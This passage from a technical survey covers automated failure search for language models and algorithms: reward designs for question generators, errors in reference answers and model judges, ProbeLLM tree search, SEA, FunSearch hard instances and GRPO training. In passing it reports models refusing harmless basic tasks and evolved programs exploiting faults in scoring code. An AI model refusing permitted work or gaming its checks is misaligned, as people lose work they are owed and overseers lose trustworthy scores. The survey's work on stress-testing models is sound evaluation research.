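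*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) trains its problem writer with the *R-Zero* reward, but adds a check before using the problems. The check compares how many replies give the most common answer with how many give the second most common. If ten replies split 5–4–1, changing one reply could change which answer leads, whereas a split of 5–1–1–1–1–1 has a clear leader. Both splits have *p*₁ = 0.5 and earn the full reward, but the check removes questions like the first. The most common answer to the remaining questions can still be wrong, even when it leads clearly.

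Comparing different models can expose some errors that one model makes consistently. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) uses three solvers: one small model at two levels of randomness, and a second model from another family. Each solver answers ten times, and its most common answer is kept. The score is the entropy of these three answers divided by log 3, which gives 0 if all agree, about 0.58 for a two-to-one split and 1 if all differ. If the first model always answers 145 and the second always answers 135, neither model's own answers vary, but the three solvers split two to one and the score is 0.58. The paper adds half of this score to a measure of disagreement among all 30 replies.

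Over eight batches of training, the entropy score rose from 0.61 to 0.72, so the problem writer learned to divide the solvers. But the score would be the same if the second model had made the mistake instead of the target. In a failure search, a split like this is a reason to check the answer, since only that check can show that the target failed.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward*, object that disagreement shows only how confused a solver is. They want image questions that the solver needs tools to answer, such as Python code for processing the picture. Their reward is the solver's accuracy with tools minus its accuracy without them. If the solver always fails without tools and succeeds nine times in ten with them, the reward is 0.9. This is closely related to AutoBencher's separability, which for two models is half the gap between their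 accuracies.

This difference helps distinguish hard questions from faulty ones, which the all-fail rule does not do. A question that the target always fails can still earn a high score, because success under the other condition shows that the question is answerable. A wrong reference answer usually makes both accuracies low, so the reward is small. The new reward also produced slightly better training results than the *R-Zero* reward. After three rounds, a 7-billion-parameter solver's overall accuracy on seven benchmarks had risen from 36.6% to 43.7%, compared with 42.2% when the problem writer used the *R-Zero* reward.

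Even an accurate solve rate does not show how much the solver would learn from a problem. *CompassPlay* (2026) objects that 1 − *s* gives the same reward to any two problems with the same solve rate. It instead compares the direction in which training on a problem would move the solver's parameters with the direction from a set of reference problems. Replacing 1 − *s* with this measure raised average accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.65 on mathematics.

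### Coarse scores and ties

Scores from a few runs can take only a few values. With four attempts and the all-fail rule, a scene in Q-DEG can score 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The optimiser proposes eight scenes at a time, so some must share a failure score, and these ties give the optimiser little guidance on which direction to take.

More runs per input would produce finer scores but leave fewer inputs to test. A budget of 3,200 attempts covers 800 scenes with four attempts each, or 80 scenes with forty. Nikoleit and colleagues could run 10,000 shuffles because packing a handful of items takes almost no time. A robot simulation is much slower.

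The problem is worse in Q-DEG because it groups scenes that produce similar activity inside the robot model into cells, and aims to find a high-failure scene for every cell. If the reward were the amount by which a new scene beats the best one already in its cell, every reward from a cell would be 0 once it contained a scene that scored 0.75, because no later scene could score higher.

Q-DEG gives denser feedback by comparing each scene with a threshold that rises gradually. Each cell's threshold *t* starts at 0. A scene with failure score *f* earns *f* − *t*, and the threshold then changes to

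(1 − *α*)*t* + *α* max(*f*, *t*), with *α* = 0.1.

When a scene scores above the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that score, and otherwise it stays the same. The table shows five invented scenes that fall into the same cell.

| Scene | Failure score | Gain over the best so far | Threshold before | Reward in Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
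| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The simple reward gives no information after the second scene. The threshold still distinguishes the third scene from the fourth, and it reduces the reward for finding the same level of failure again. A scene that scores 0.5 would earn a reward of 0.5 in an empty cell but less than 0.3 in this cell after the fifth scene. This encourages the optimiser to move to other cells before the reward in this one reaches zero. Q-DEG also subtracts a penalty when it has to repair a scene that no longer matches the instruction, for example by moving a bowl back beside a plate, so scenes with equal failure scores can receive different rewards.

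The thresholds make better use of the scores, but they don't make any single score more accurate. If the target's true failure rate on a scene is 40%, it will still fail exactly three of four attempts about 15% of the time, and the scene will then get the maximum score of 0.75. Revealing the mistake would take more attempts on that scene.

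## How a real failure is told from a faulty test

A high fitness score can mean that the target did badly or that the test was bad. To record a real failure, a search has to judge correctly both that the candidate input is a fair test and that the target's result is wrong. In the arithmetic example, the question about the minutes in a month is unfair because it has several defensible answers. Converting 2.25 hours to minutes is fair, but the search will still record a false failure if the reference answer is 145 instead of 135, or if the verifier rejects "2 hours and 15 minutes" because it isn't the number 135. The verifier can also accept a wrong reply, which hides a real failure.

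False failures can outnumber real ones. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded answers that existing benchmarks had counted as errors. On HLE-Physics, a set of very hard physics questions, they traced 86 of 98 recorded errors to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the models. On PRISM-Physics, they traced 26 of 74 errors to the benchmark, 48 to the grader and none to the models.

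Sometimes the target gives no answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of basic tasks, sorted 5,823 failed runs from 18 models. Wrong answers made up 95%, refusals 3%, replies cut off at the length limit 2%, and faults in the testing software 0.1%. The paper counted refusals as failures because a model has no good reason to refuse a harmless basic task. A search should record cut-off replies separately, since a higher length limit might prevent them without changing the model.

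### Getting the reference answer right

Code is the most dependable source of answers for tasks that a program can compute. In AutoBencher, the generator writes Python code for each mathematics question. Li and colleagues doubted that crowd workers could check the reference answers, so they asked doctoral students in computer science, who found errors in 3% of them.

But even when the code is correct, a question may not test the topic in its label. For the topic "probability of two dependent events", AutoBencher generated a question about the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin. The reference answer, 0.08333, is correct, but the two events are independent. If a model failed this question, a developer who trusted the label would wrongly look for a weakness with dependent events.

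Code is also less reliable when it measures something instead of calculating it. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) uses measurements to label how programs' running time and memory use grow with input size. These labels match human annotations for 84% of the samples for time and 82% for memory.

For optimisation algorithms, a second algorithm can take the place of a reference answer. *MOSAIC* (2026) scores a problem instance by dividing one algorithm's result by another's. If one algorithm packs some items into two bins and the other needs three, the two-bin packing proves that the third bin was unnecessary, and a program can confirm this by adding up the sizes. But two algorithms that do equally badly get a ratio of 1, which hides the failure. In work by Nikoleit and colleagues, human experts turned the patterns the language model had found into general constructions with mathematical proofs, so the result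 no longer rests on a sampled average.

For factual questions, the usual safeguard is a source document. Li and colleagues audited AutoBencher's Wikipedia-based questions by having GPT-4 Turbo pick the paragraph that seemed to support each answer and crowd workers judge the answer against it. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, other workers received the whole article. The error rate was 3% in economics and about 7% in history and science. (The main text gives 6.7% for history and 7.2% for science, while the appendix swaps these two figures.) Across all subjects, including mathematics, it was about 5%.

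A question can be bad even if the article supports its reference answer, as with the question about Fordism. One of AutoBencher's science questions asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct shellfish, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The reference answer is that they "suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event". A target model that described their losses in the main event would answer the question as written, but the judge could mark it wrong.

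A generator can also look up or compute each answer as it writes. In the ProbeLLM search, Huang and colleagues gave the generator web search and a Python environment. If its code fails, the generator receives the error message and can retry up to three times before the system discards the question. Five annotators, four of them doctoral students in computer science, then rated a sample. On average, they considered 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. They saw each answer alongside its evidence, which helps in spotting a mismatch, but they could easily have missed that a question had another good answer.

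### Checking that the test is fair

Simple rules can catch some unfair tests before they reach the target. For example, STELLAR removes the cuisine from a request for a hospital. It then updates the request's features in the search, so that the search links the score to the request the assistant received. A request can also be unfair because it has no good answer. When no venue in the database matches, Sorokin and colleagues give the assistant full marks for returning no venues, and they leave these requests out of the failure count even if the reply is badly worded.

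Repairing faulty tests keeps some that a stricter system would discard, but it may change which kinds of tests remain. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a system that generates scenes for testing industrial robots, revises scenes that fail its checks. Its developers warn that repeated revision may favour layouts and objects that are easier to verify, but they have not measured the effect.

Jain and colleagues use a stronger model to judge whether a question about a photograph is ambiguous, because rules can't capture this. To avoid relying on the verifier used to train the generator, they measured their main results with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and compared its judgments with five crowd-worker annotations per case. The model and the workers agreed on validity in 80% of 2,000 cases and on whether the target had failed in 75% of 1,200 cases.

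The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 83% of the trained generator's questions. If people accepted a similar share, a checker that approved every question would agree with them about 83% of the time. The target failed on roughly half of the valid questions, so guessing would produce agreement only about half the time. This makes the 75% figure more informative, though it still means that people and the model disagreed on one verdict in four.

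The fairness of a safety test depends on where the tester sets the threshold for harm. In AutoBencher's safety tests, two people rated each request from 1, completely safe to answer, to 5, extremely harmful. Li and colleagues removed only requests with an average of 1, so a request stayed in if one person gave it a 1 and the other a 2. By this standard, 98.4% of the requests counted as harmful. One of these was a request to identify the psychological triggers used in a cryptocurrency scam, and GPT-4o-mini listed scarcity, urgency and the fear of missing out. Testers would disagree about whether that reply is a safety failure or consumer education.

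### Judging the target's reply

With a reliable reference answer, the verifier only has to compare the meaning of two answers. In the ProbeLLM evaluation, human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's judgments on every reply they checked. But this agreement covers only the comparison. If the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect judge will mark a correct reply as a failure.

Judging is harder when many replies would be acceptable. To test the judge for their in-car assistants, Sorokin and colleagues asked ten people from BMW to rate 30 pairs of requests and replies. GPT-4o-mini, the model they chose as the judge, reached an F1 score of 0.71 against the majority view. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a judge raises few false alarms and misses few cases. On 1,000 examples from an existing safety dataset, the same model scored 0.79.

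Disagreement among the human raters limits how good the judge can appear, because it can't match all of them. The researchers measured the raters' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.62 for whether a reply addressed the request but only 0.43 for how direct the reply was.

A judge's accuracy also depends on the form of the verdict. DeepSeek-V3 was the best of the seven models at yes-or-no safety verdicts, with an F1 score of 0.80, but its F1 fell to 0.40 when it gave scores between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.79 on both. STELLAR's safety tests need both forms, because the search uses the scores and the final failure count uses the yes-or-no verdicts.

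Code can do part of the judging. For navigation, a program compares the suggested venue with the request, giving the type of venue a weight of 2 and every other feature a weight of 1. A reply fails if its score is below 0.75 out of 1. Suppose a driver asks for an Italian restaurant with a rating of 4 and parking, and the assistant finds one that meets every condition except parking. The score is 4/5, or 0.8, so the reply passes even though the driver might reject the restaurant.

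### Why stronger targets need cleaner tests

A small share of wrong reference answers can account for a large share of the recorded failures. Let *q* be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer and *e* the target's error rate on the sound questions. Assume that the verifier always marks the target wrong when the reference is wrong, and judges correctly otherwise. The wrong references then produce failures on a share *q* of all questions, and the target's own errors produce failures on a share (1 − *q*)*e*. The share of recorded failures that come from wrong references is therefore

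*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*).

For example, if 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, a target that errs on 40% of the other 950 makes 380 real errors, and wrong references account for 50 of its 430 recorded failures, or 12%. A target that errs on only 5% of the 950 makes about 48 real errors, and wrong references account for 51% of its recorded failures.

| Target's error rate on sound questions | False failures if 1% of references are wrong | False failures if 5% of references are wrong |
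|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 12% |
| 20% | 5% | 21% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% |

The same tests therefore become less trustworthy as the target improves. To keep false failures below a tenth of the total, a tester can accept wrong references on about 4% of questions if the target errs 40% of the time, but on only about 0.6% if it errs 5% of the time.

The denominator is the recorded failure rate, so a tester who has audited the reference answers can estimate the share of false failures by dividing *q* by that rate. In the ProbeLLM experiments, the average recorded failure rate was 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29% for the much newer GPT-5.2. If 6.4% of the references were wrong for both models, as the human ratings suggest, false failures would make up about 9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's recorded failures and 22% of GPT-5.2's.

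The formula assumes that the target never matches a wrong reference. A target can do so by luck, especially on multiple-choice questions, or because it learned the same mistake from its training data. If this happens on a share *s* of the questions with wrong references, *q*(1 − *s*) replaces *q* in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. With *q* and *e* both at 5% and *s* at 20%, the share of false failures falls from 51% to 46%. The formula also assumes that the wrong references existed before the search began, but a search that rewards failure may generate more of them as it runs.

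Benchmarks made by keeping only the questions that models fail can show the same effect. *BigO(Bench)* cites an estimate that 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that in ImageNet-Hard, which keeps images that models find difficult, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different audits. The effect did not appear in AdVQA, a set of difficult questions about images, where the researchers expected more disputed answers than in the ordinary set VQA v2 but found fewer.

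Errors in the reference answers can also lead a developer to choose a worse model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research in which benchmarks with many wrong labels had this effect.

One remedy is to have people recheck the recorded failures. This takes less work as targets improve, because there are fewer failures to check. In the example above, a target that errs on 5% of sound questions leaves about 98 failures to read instead of 1,000 questions. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of research problems in theoretical physics, the researchers initially thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made several errors. When they consulted the experts who had written the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and the model's answers matched the corrected versions. By the final count, the model had failed only one problem in the version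 of the test meant to resemble real research conditions.

Rechecking only failures can raise a target's score but never lower it. If the target and the reference make the same mistake, the case counts as a success and nobody looks at it. To estimate how many failures the search missed, a tester also has to check a sample of the successes.

### Tasks with no reference answer

Some tasks have no recorded correct answer. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out that when the generator and solver come from the same model, there is no reason to trust the generator's answer over the solver's. They have the solver answer each arithmetic or algebra question several times and count the most common answer as correct, a method also used in *R-Zero*.

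A majority vote reduces random mistakes. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the majority of nine answers is right 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same majorities are wrong 73% and about 98% of the time. Adding votes makes it clearer which answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is correct.

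One sample in the study shows how this could go wrong. The problem was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which equals about 235.69. The solver calculated the division as about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. If most of its attempts did the same, the vote would make 235 the reference answer, and the system would mark as wrong any attempt that kept the decimals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

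If a question has exactly one correct answer and the target gives two different answers, at least one of them is a failure, even if the tester doesn't know which. Using disagreement as evidence of failure therefore requires checking that the question has only one correct answer.

Programming offers a better substitute, because running a program is often easier than writing it correctly. Chen and colleagues have the model that writes a programming problem also write five tests, each with an input and the expected output. The solver's score is the share of tests its program passes. But the model can get an expected output wrong, in which case a correct program would pass only four of the five tests and appear to have partly failed. Because the problem writer receives its full reward whenever the solver passes some tests but not all, it would be rewarded for its own mistake.

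A model judge without a reference answer is most useful when the evidence is in the text it is given. It can check whether the assistant refused, replied in the wrong language or ignored a condition in the request. On a question of fact, it can rely only on what it learned in training, and it will accept a wrong answer if it has the same error as the target. It can also be wrong when the evidence is in the text, as in the safety tests by Moshood and colleagues, where the classifiers raised mostly false alarms.

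A verdict is easier to trust if the judge names a specific fault that someone can check. One of the failures in the ProbeLLM study came from a request to design a database for a public library. Many designs would be acceptable, so a difference from the reference design proves little. But the request asked for a design that prevents inconsistent updates, and the target stored authors' names in both the books table and a separate authors table. It also wrote rules that most relational database systems cannot enforce. A developer can confirm the duplicated names by reading the design and test the rules by running them in a database.

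## Searching with a generator that is not trained

When the generator's parameters stay fixed, scores can guide the search only by changing what the generator is given to work from next. The search records earlier candidate inputs and their scores, then selects from this record either examples for the generator's instructions or material for the next questions. AutoBencher does this with its running list of topics, and STELLAR with its population of feature lists. The approach needs no training run and works with commercial models whose parameters the tester can't change. But the generator retains nothing between requests, so an earlier failure can influence a new question only if the search selects it from the record.

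### A tree of test cases

ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs use to decide which moves to analyze further. Each node in a tree is a question the target has already answered, stored with its reference answer, the target's reply and the verdict on that reply. A new question becomes a child of the question it was based on. The search starts with existing benchmark questions that the target got wrong and places each one in two trees, one for each way of writing new questions.

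The first way, broad expansion ("Macro" in the paper), is to look for new subjects. The system groups the questions so far by meaning and shows the generator the most typical question from each group. The generator must then write a question on a different subject from all of them. Local expansion ("Micro") keeps the subject and changes details such as names or quantities. If the target had failed to convert 2.25 hours to minutes, local expansion might produce a question about converting 3.4 hours, while broad expansion might produce one about exchange rates.

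Each node *v* has a visit count *N*(*v*), the number of questions the search has generated by going through that node, and a failure count *E*(*v*), the number of those questions the target got wrong. To decide where to add a question, the search starts at the top and repeatedly moves from a parent *u* to the child *v* with the highest value of

*E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + *β*√(ln *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*)).

This is the UCB1 rule that ProEval uses to choose topics, except that *β*, the weight of the bonus for rarely visited branches, can vary instead of being fixed at √2. The search stops descending when it reaches a node with room for another child, and the generator writes a question from that node. After the verdict, every node on the path gains one visit, and one failure if the target was wrong. The search also uses this rule at the start of each descent to choose between the broad tree and the local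 one.

Suppose a parent has 12 visits, *β* is 1, and there are two branches to choose from.

| Branch | Failures | Visits | Failure rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.11 | 1.61 |

The search chooses B, although A has the higher failure rate, because two questions are too few to judge a branch. If the target answers the next two questions from B correctly, B's total drops to 1.06, while A's rises to 1.11 because the parent now has 14 visits. The search then returns to A. The outcome depends heavily on *β*. With any value below about 0.16, the search would have chosen A instead of B at the start.

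Huang and colleagues prove that the average failure rate approaches that of the best branch as the run gets longer. The proof relies on a limit on how often the rule visits a worse branch, which is 8 ln *n* / Δ² + 1 + π²/3 after *n* visits to the parent, where Δ is the difference between the two branches' failure rates. With 100 visits and a difference of 0.3, the limit is about 414, more than four times the total number of visits. The guarantee therefore means little for a run of 100 questions, and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

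The main experiment used GPT-5.2 as the generator and tested 12 target models. The starting questions came from five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python tasks), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The search ran for 100 steps per benchmark, or 500 per target. Failure rates ranged from 31% for gpt-oss-20b on questions derived from SuperGLUE to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on questions derived from MBPP. All 12 targets date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have superseded several of them, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini.

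The researchers also compared ProbeLLM with AutoDetect, a 2024 system that groups a target's poor answers into topics and writes harder questions on each topic for up to three rounds. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the failure rate averaged over the five benchmarks was 50% with AutoDetect and 80% with ProbeLLM. Human raters also judged ProbeLLM's questions to be better written and more often correct, which the researchers attribute to the generator's access to web search and Python. These tools may also explain part of the difference in failure rates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tree contributed.

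Two other results are hard to interpret. First, questions deeper in the tree had higher failure rates on four of the five benchmarks. The search goes deep mainly where the target keeps failing, so this pattern would appear even if building on a failed question did nothing to make the next one harder. Second, all four targets tested with both generators failed more often when Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions than when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the failure rates were 56% and 31%. Claude is the stronger model, so it would be surprising if Llama's questions were harder. Llama may instead have written more wrong reference answers, in which case the search would count some correct answers as failures.

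With GPT-5.2 as the generator, a question took an average of about 2,900 to 5,700 tokens and cost less than 10 cents. Testing one target with 500 questions would cost less than $50. If the target fails 30% of the questions, each recorded failure costs at most about 33 cents.

### Searching near past errors

A search can also use past failures to choose what the generator reads. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, introduced stochastic error ascent (SEA), which searches 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for facts a model doesn't know. Testing the model on every paragraph would be too expensive, so SEA looks next at paragraphs similar to those the model got wrong. This relies on the assumption that a model's errors have something in common.

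The first batch contains 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them so that one awkward phrasing doesn't decide the result, producing 25 questions per paragraph. If the target gets more than half of them wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error". The system then finds the 50 paragraphs closest in meaning to each source error and draws the next batch of 40 at random from these. To save time, it first compares article summaries and then compares individual paragraphs only in the closest articles.

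Some source errors lead to few new errors, so SEA records which paragraphs each one led to. It averages the target's error rates on all of these descendants and drops the source error if the average is below 0.5. For example, a source error about a medieval treaty might lead to three paragraphs with error rates of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so SEA would stop looking for paragraphs similar to the one about the treaty.

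Song and colleagues ran the search on eight models for 20 rounds, or 20,000 questions per model. In a comparison using 2,000 questions from each method, the average error rate was 38% with SEA and 30% with AutoBencher. The largest gap they highlight was for DeepSeek-V3, at 42% and 26%. They also report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, a system in which the generator relies on its own knowledge. That figure is less informative because it compares failed paragraphs in one system with failed tasks in the other.

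On the four models tested, the cumulative error rate kept climbing with the full SEA method but hardly rose with a version that picks every batch at random. A third version, which kept the unproductive source errors, fell behind the full method after a few rounds. All three versions used the same question writer and format, so the differences are good evidence that a model's past errors help predict where it will fail next.

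The quality of the questions is less certain. Five students checked 1,000 of them and found every reference answer in the corresponding paragraph. But the target is given only the question, and someone who has the paragraph may not notice that a question is unclear without it.

Writing the questions cost about $30 per model. Getting the target's answers cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which produced long reasoning even for multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the first batch. If none of its 40 paragraphs exposes a particular weakness, a search that moves only to similar paragraphs may never find it.

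ProEval can give its generator example questions that the target has never answered. Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a statistical model, trained on other language models' results, to predict the target's failure score *μ* on each question in a benchmark and the uncertainty *σ* of that prediction. ProEval considers the questions for which *μ* + *βσ* is at least a threshold *λ* and picks the most uncertain ones as examples. Suppose *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.5. A question with a predicted score of 0.35 and an uncertainty of 0.2 qualifies, because the sum is 0.55. ProEval would choose it over one with a predicted score of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.05, because the first result would be more informative. Some of the examples may therefore be questions the target can answer.

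### Programs that output hard instances

This kind of search has succeeded most clearly on classical algorithms, whose failures a program can measure. Nikoleit and colleagues used FunSearch, a method from Google DeepMind in which a language model repeatedly rewrites short Python programs. In their version, each program outputs a problem instance, such as a list of item sizes for bin packing. The system runs the program, gives the instance to the algorithm under test, and scores how far the result is from the best possible one. It stores the program and its score in a database. For the next attempt, it shows the generator an earlier program from the database and asks for a similar one with a better score. The system never shows the generator the scoring function, so the scores influence the generator only by affecting which programs it is shown.

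For bin packing, the target was Best-Fit, the fullest-bin rule described earlier, with the items arriving in random order. The search began with a program that listed items of sizes 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, for bins of size 1. One of the best programs it found listed items of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, then replaced the first with seven items of 0.114 and the last with five items of 0.08. On this instance, Best-Fit used on average 1.497 times as many bins as necessary. Mistral NeMo, a small model from 2024, wrote the program.

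The researchers applied the same method to three other problems. The table shows the largest ratios they found. A higher ratio means a worse failure.

| Problem | Previously known | Direct search over numbers | FunSearch | After human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Nested clustering | 1 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Gasoline problem | 2 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |
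| Knapsack | 2 | 1.93 | 646.92 | No fixed limit |

Nested clustering measures how much worse groupings become when small groups must fit inside larger ones. The gasoline problem is to place fuel cans along a circular route so that a car can complete it with the smallest possible tank. The knapsack ratio is the comparison of list lengths described earlier.

The direct search changed the numbers at random and kept improvements. In bin packing, its score of 1.478 was close to FunSearch's, but its best instance was a list of 13 sizes between 0.003 and 0.540 with no obvious pattern. FunSearch's program consisted mostly of two groups of equal items. The researchers removed the two leftover items, 0.2 and 0.6, and tried *a* items of size 1/*a* with *b* items of size 1/*b*. This led to the general construction given earlier, with *m* items of size *m* + 1 and *m* + 1 items of size *m* in bins of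 size *m*(*m* + 1).

The items' total size is exactly two full bins, so a two-bin packing must fill both bins completely. Because *m* and *m* + 1 have no common factor, only items of a single size can fill a bin exactly. Best-Fit therefore needs a third bin as soon as it mixes the two sizes in one bin. It avoids mixing them only if the first *m* items are all the same size. If items of equal size are treated as identical, this happens in *m* + 2 of the possible orders. For *m* = 2, these are the 4 orders out of 10 counted earlier. For *m* = 6 it is 8 out of 1,716, which gives an average ratio of 1.498, and for *m* = 10 it is 12 out of 352,716. The average ratio therefore approaches 1.5 as *m* grows. Earlier work had shown that the ratio can never exceed 1.7, so the worst case lies between 1.5 and 1.7.

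Exact scoring made this step possible. A program can count the bins Best-Fit uses, and an exact solver can find the minimum number, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a reply. Only the average over random orders was estimated, and the proof makes that estimate unnecessary. The proof also holds however the instance was found. In the knapsack experiments, for example, the scoring code had a bug that underestimated the length of some lists. The bug could have misled the search, but it can't affect the theorem, which says that the algorithm's running time can grow faster than any power of the combined size of its input and output.

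A computed failure without a proof supports a narrower conclusion. In the gasoline problem, one instance with a ratio above 2 disproved the conjecture that the algorithm's ratio never exceeds 2. The calculated ratios also appear to approach 4, 6 and 8 for problems with two, three and four dimensions, but the researchers could not prove that this trend continues. A chatbot's failures usually support even narrower conclusions, because the verdict may depend on another model and researchers can seldom derive the target's behaviour on new inputs from a rule.

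In the experiments, a fixed generator's results also depended on the program it started from. When the first bin-packing program was a plain list of numbers, the generator mostly replaced them with other numbers. When the first program used a loop to create items of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the score started low but kept improving. Starting from the best construction then known gave a high initial score that soon stopped rising. GPT-4.1 mini wrote better programs on average than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, but nano's best program was slightly better. A search that keeps only its best result can benefit from a generator whose output varies more. The method also failed on some problems, including a version of nested clustering that uses squared distances.

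### Guidance compared with more attempts

The comparison with direct search does not show that FunSearch was worth the extra computation. Each trial of the direct search ran for three minutes without a language model, while FunSearch needed hundreds or thousands of model calls. The comparison also does not show whether the language model needed to see earlier programs. It might have done as well by writing many programs independently, from the task description alone. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined how to make such comparisons fairly, but they tested evolutionary search on optimisation and mathematics tasks, not on finding failures.

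The first, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 separate runs of 200 steps each. The ranking of the systems depended on the budget. On a task about sending data between cloud servers at low cost, EvoX came last when each system had one run and first when each had 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied. With a tenth of the full budget on a scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps.

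The second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), compared the same three systems with independent sampling. Researchers usually let both methods generate the same number of programs. But each program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens with evolutionary search and 4,000 to 6,000 with independent sampling, because the instructions in evolutionary search include earlier programs. Generating equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolutionary search about six times the computing budget.

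The researchers then gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed programs that had exploited faults in the scoring. Evolutionary search beat independent sampling by 5% or less on 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, did slightly worse on one, and did 23% to 28% better on the other three. Those three were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the task is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Evolutionary search does well there because a good arrangement can keep improving through small changes.

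These results used GPT-5 mini. On the cloud-server task, evolutionary search made little difference with GPT-5 mini but was 53% to 59% better with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison may also understate evolutionary search, because it stopped at a budget where independent sampling had almost levelled off and evolutionary search was still improving.

Failure search has a different goal from these tasks, where only the best program counts. A tester usually wants many failures. If a test costs *c* tokens and the target fails a share *f* of the tests, a budget of *B* tokens finds *Bf*/*c* failures. Guidance therefore finds more failures for the same budget only if

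*f*(guided) / *f*(unguided) > *c*(guided) / *c*(unguided).

If guidance made each test take six times as much compute, it would have to raise the failure rate more than sixfold to be worthwhile. In the ProEval results reported earlier, the gains ranged from a factor of 1.09 to a factor of 3.7. ProEval probably adds much less compute than the evolutionary systems do, since its instructions include a few short questions instead of whole programs, but a 10% increase would still cancel the smallest gain.

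Guidance takes far fewer resources when it is not part of the generator's instructions. In SEA, the generator receives one paragraph whether the system chose it at random or because of past errors. STELLAR's generator likewise receives one list of features, however the search selected it. The follow-up study to STELLAR, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, gave guided and random search two hours each in 18 test configurations, covering eight language models and more than a million tests. Guided search found substantially more failures in nearly all configurations. Equal time does not mean exactly equal use of resources. A language model also judged the replies, so some of the extra failures may be judging errors. But the result is consistent with SEA's comparison with random selection, and together they are the best evidence here that guidance can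 be worth the resources it takes in failure search.

ProbeLLM is closer to the evolutionary systems because its generator has to read earlier questions before writing a new one. A researcher could measure what its tree adds by giving the same generator the same tools and number of tokens, having it write questions without seeing earlier results, and comparing the number of confirmed failures.

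## Training the generator by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the generator itself instead of its instructions. After each batch of tests, a training algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring questions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The adjustments also carry over to new material, so a generator rewarded for asking about small objects in a kitchen may start asking about them in a street.

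### Group relative policy optimisation

Jain and colleagues trained their generator of image questions with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each photograph, the generator writes a group of outputs, and each output receives a reward. GRPO makes outputs with rewards above the group's average more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. Comparing outputs within a group accounts for some photographs being harder for the target than others. If only one question about a simple photograph fools the target, that question probably has something the others lack, but if every question about a cluttered photograph does, the failures are mostly due to the photograph.

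In symbols, output *g* in a group with rewards *R*₁, …, *R*_G has the advantage

*A* = (*R*_g − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the arithmetic generator writes four questions. The target fails one (reward 1) and answers two correctly (reward 0), and the verifier rejects the fourth as invalid (reward −1). The mean reward is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the question the target failed more likely and the invalid one less likely.

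GRPO also limits how far a single update can go. For each token, it computes the ratio

*r* = π(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far),

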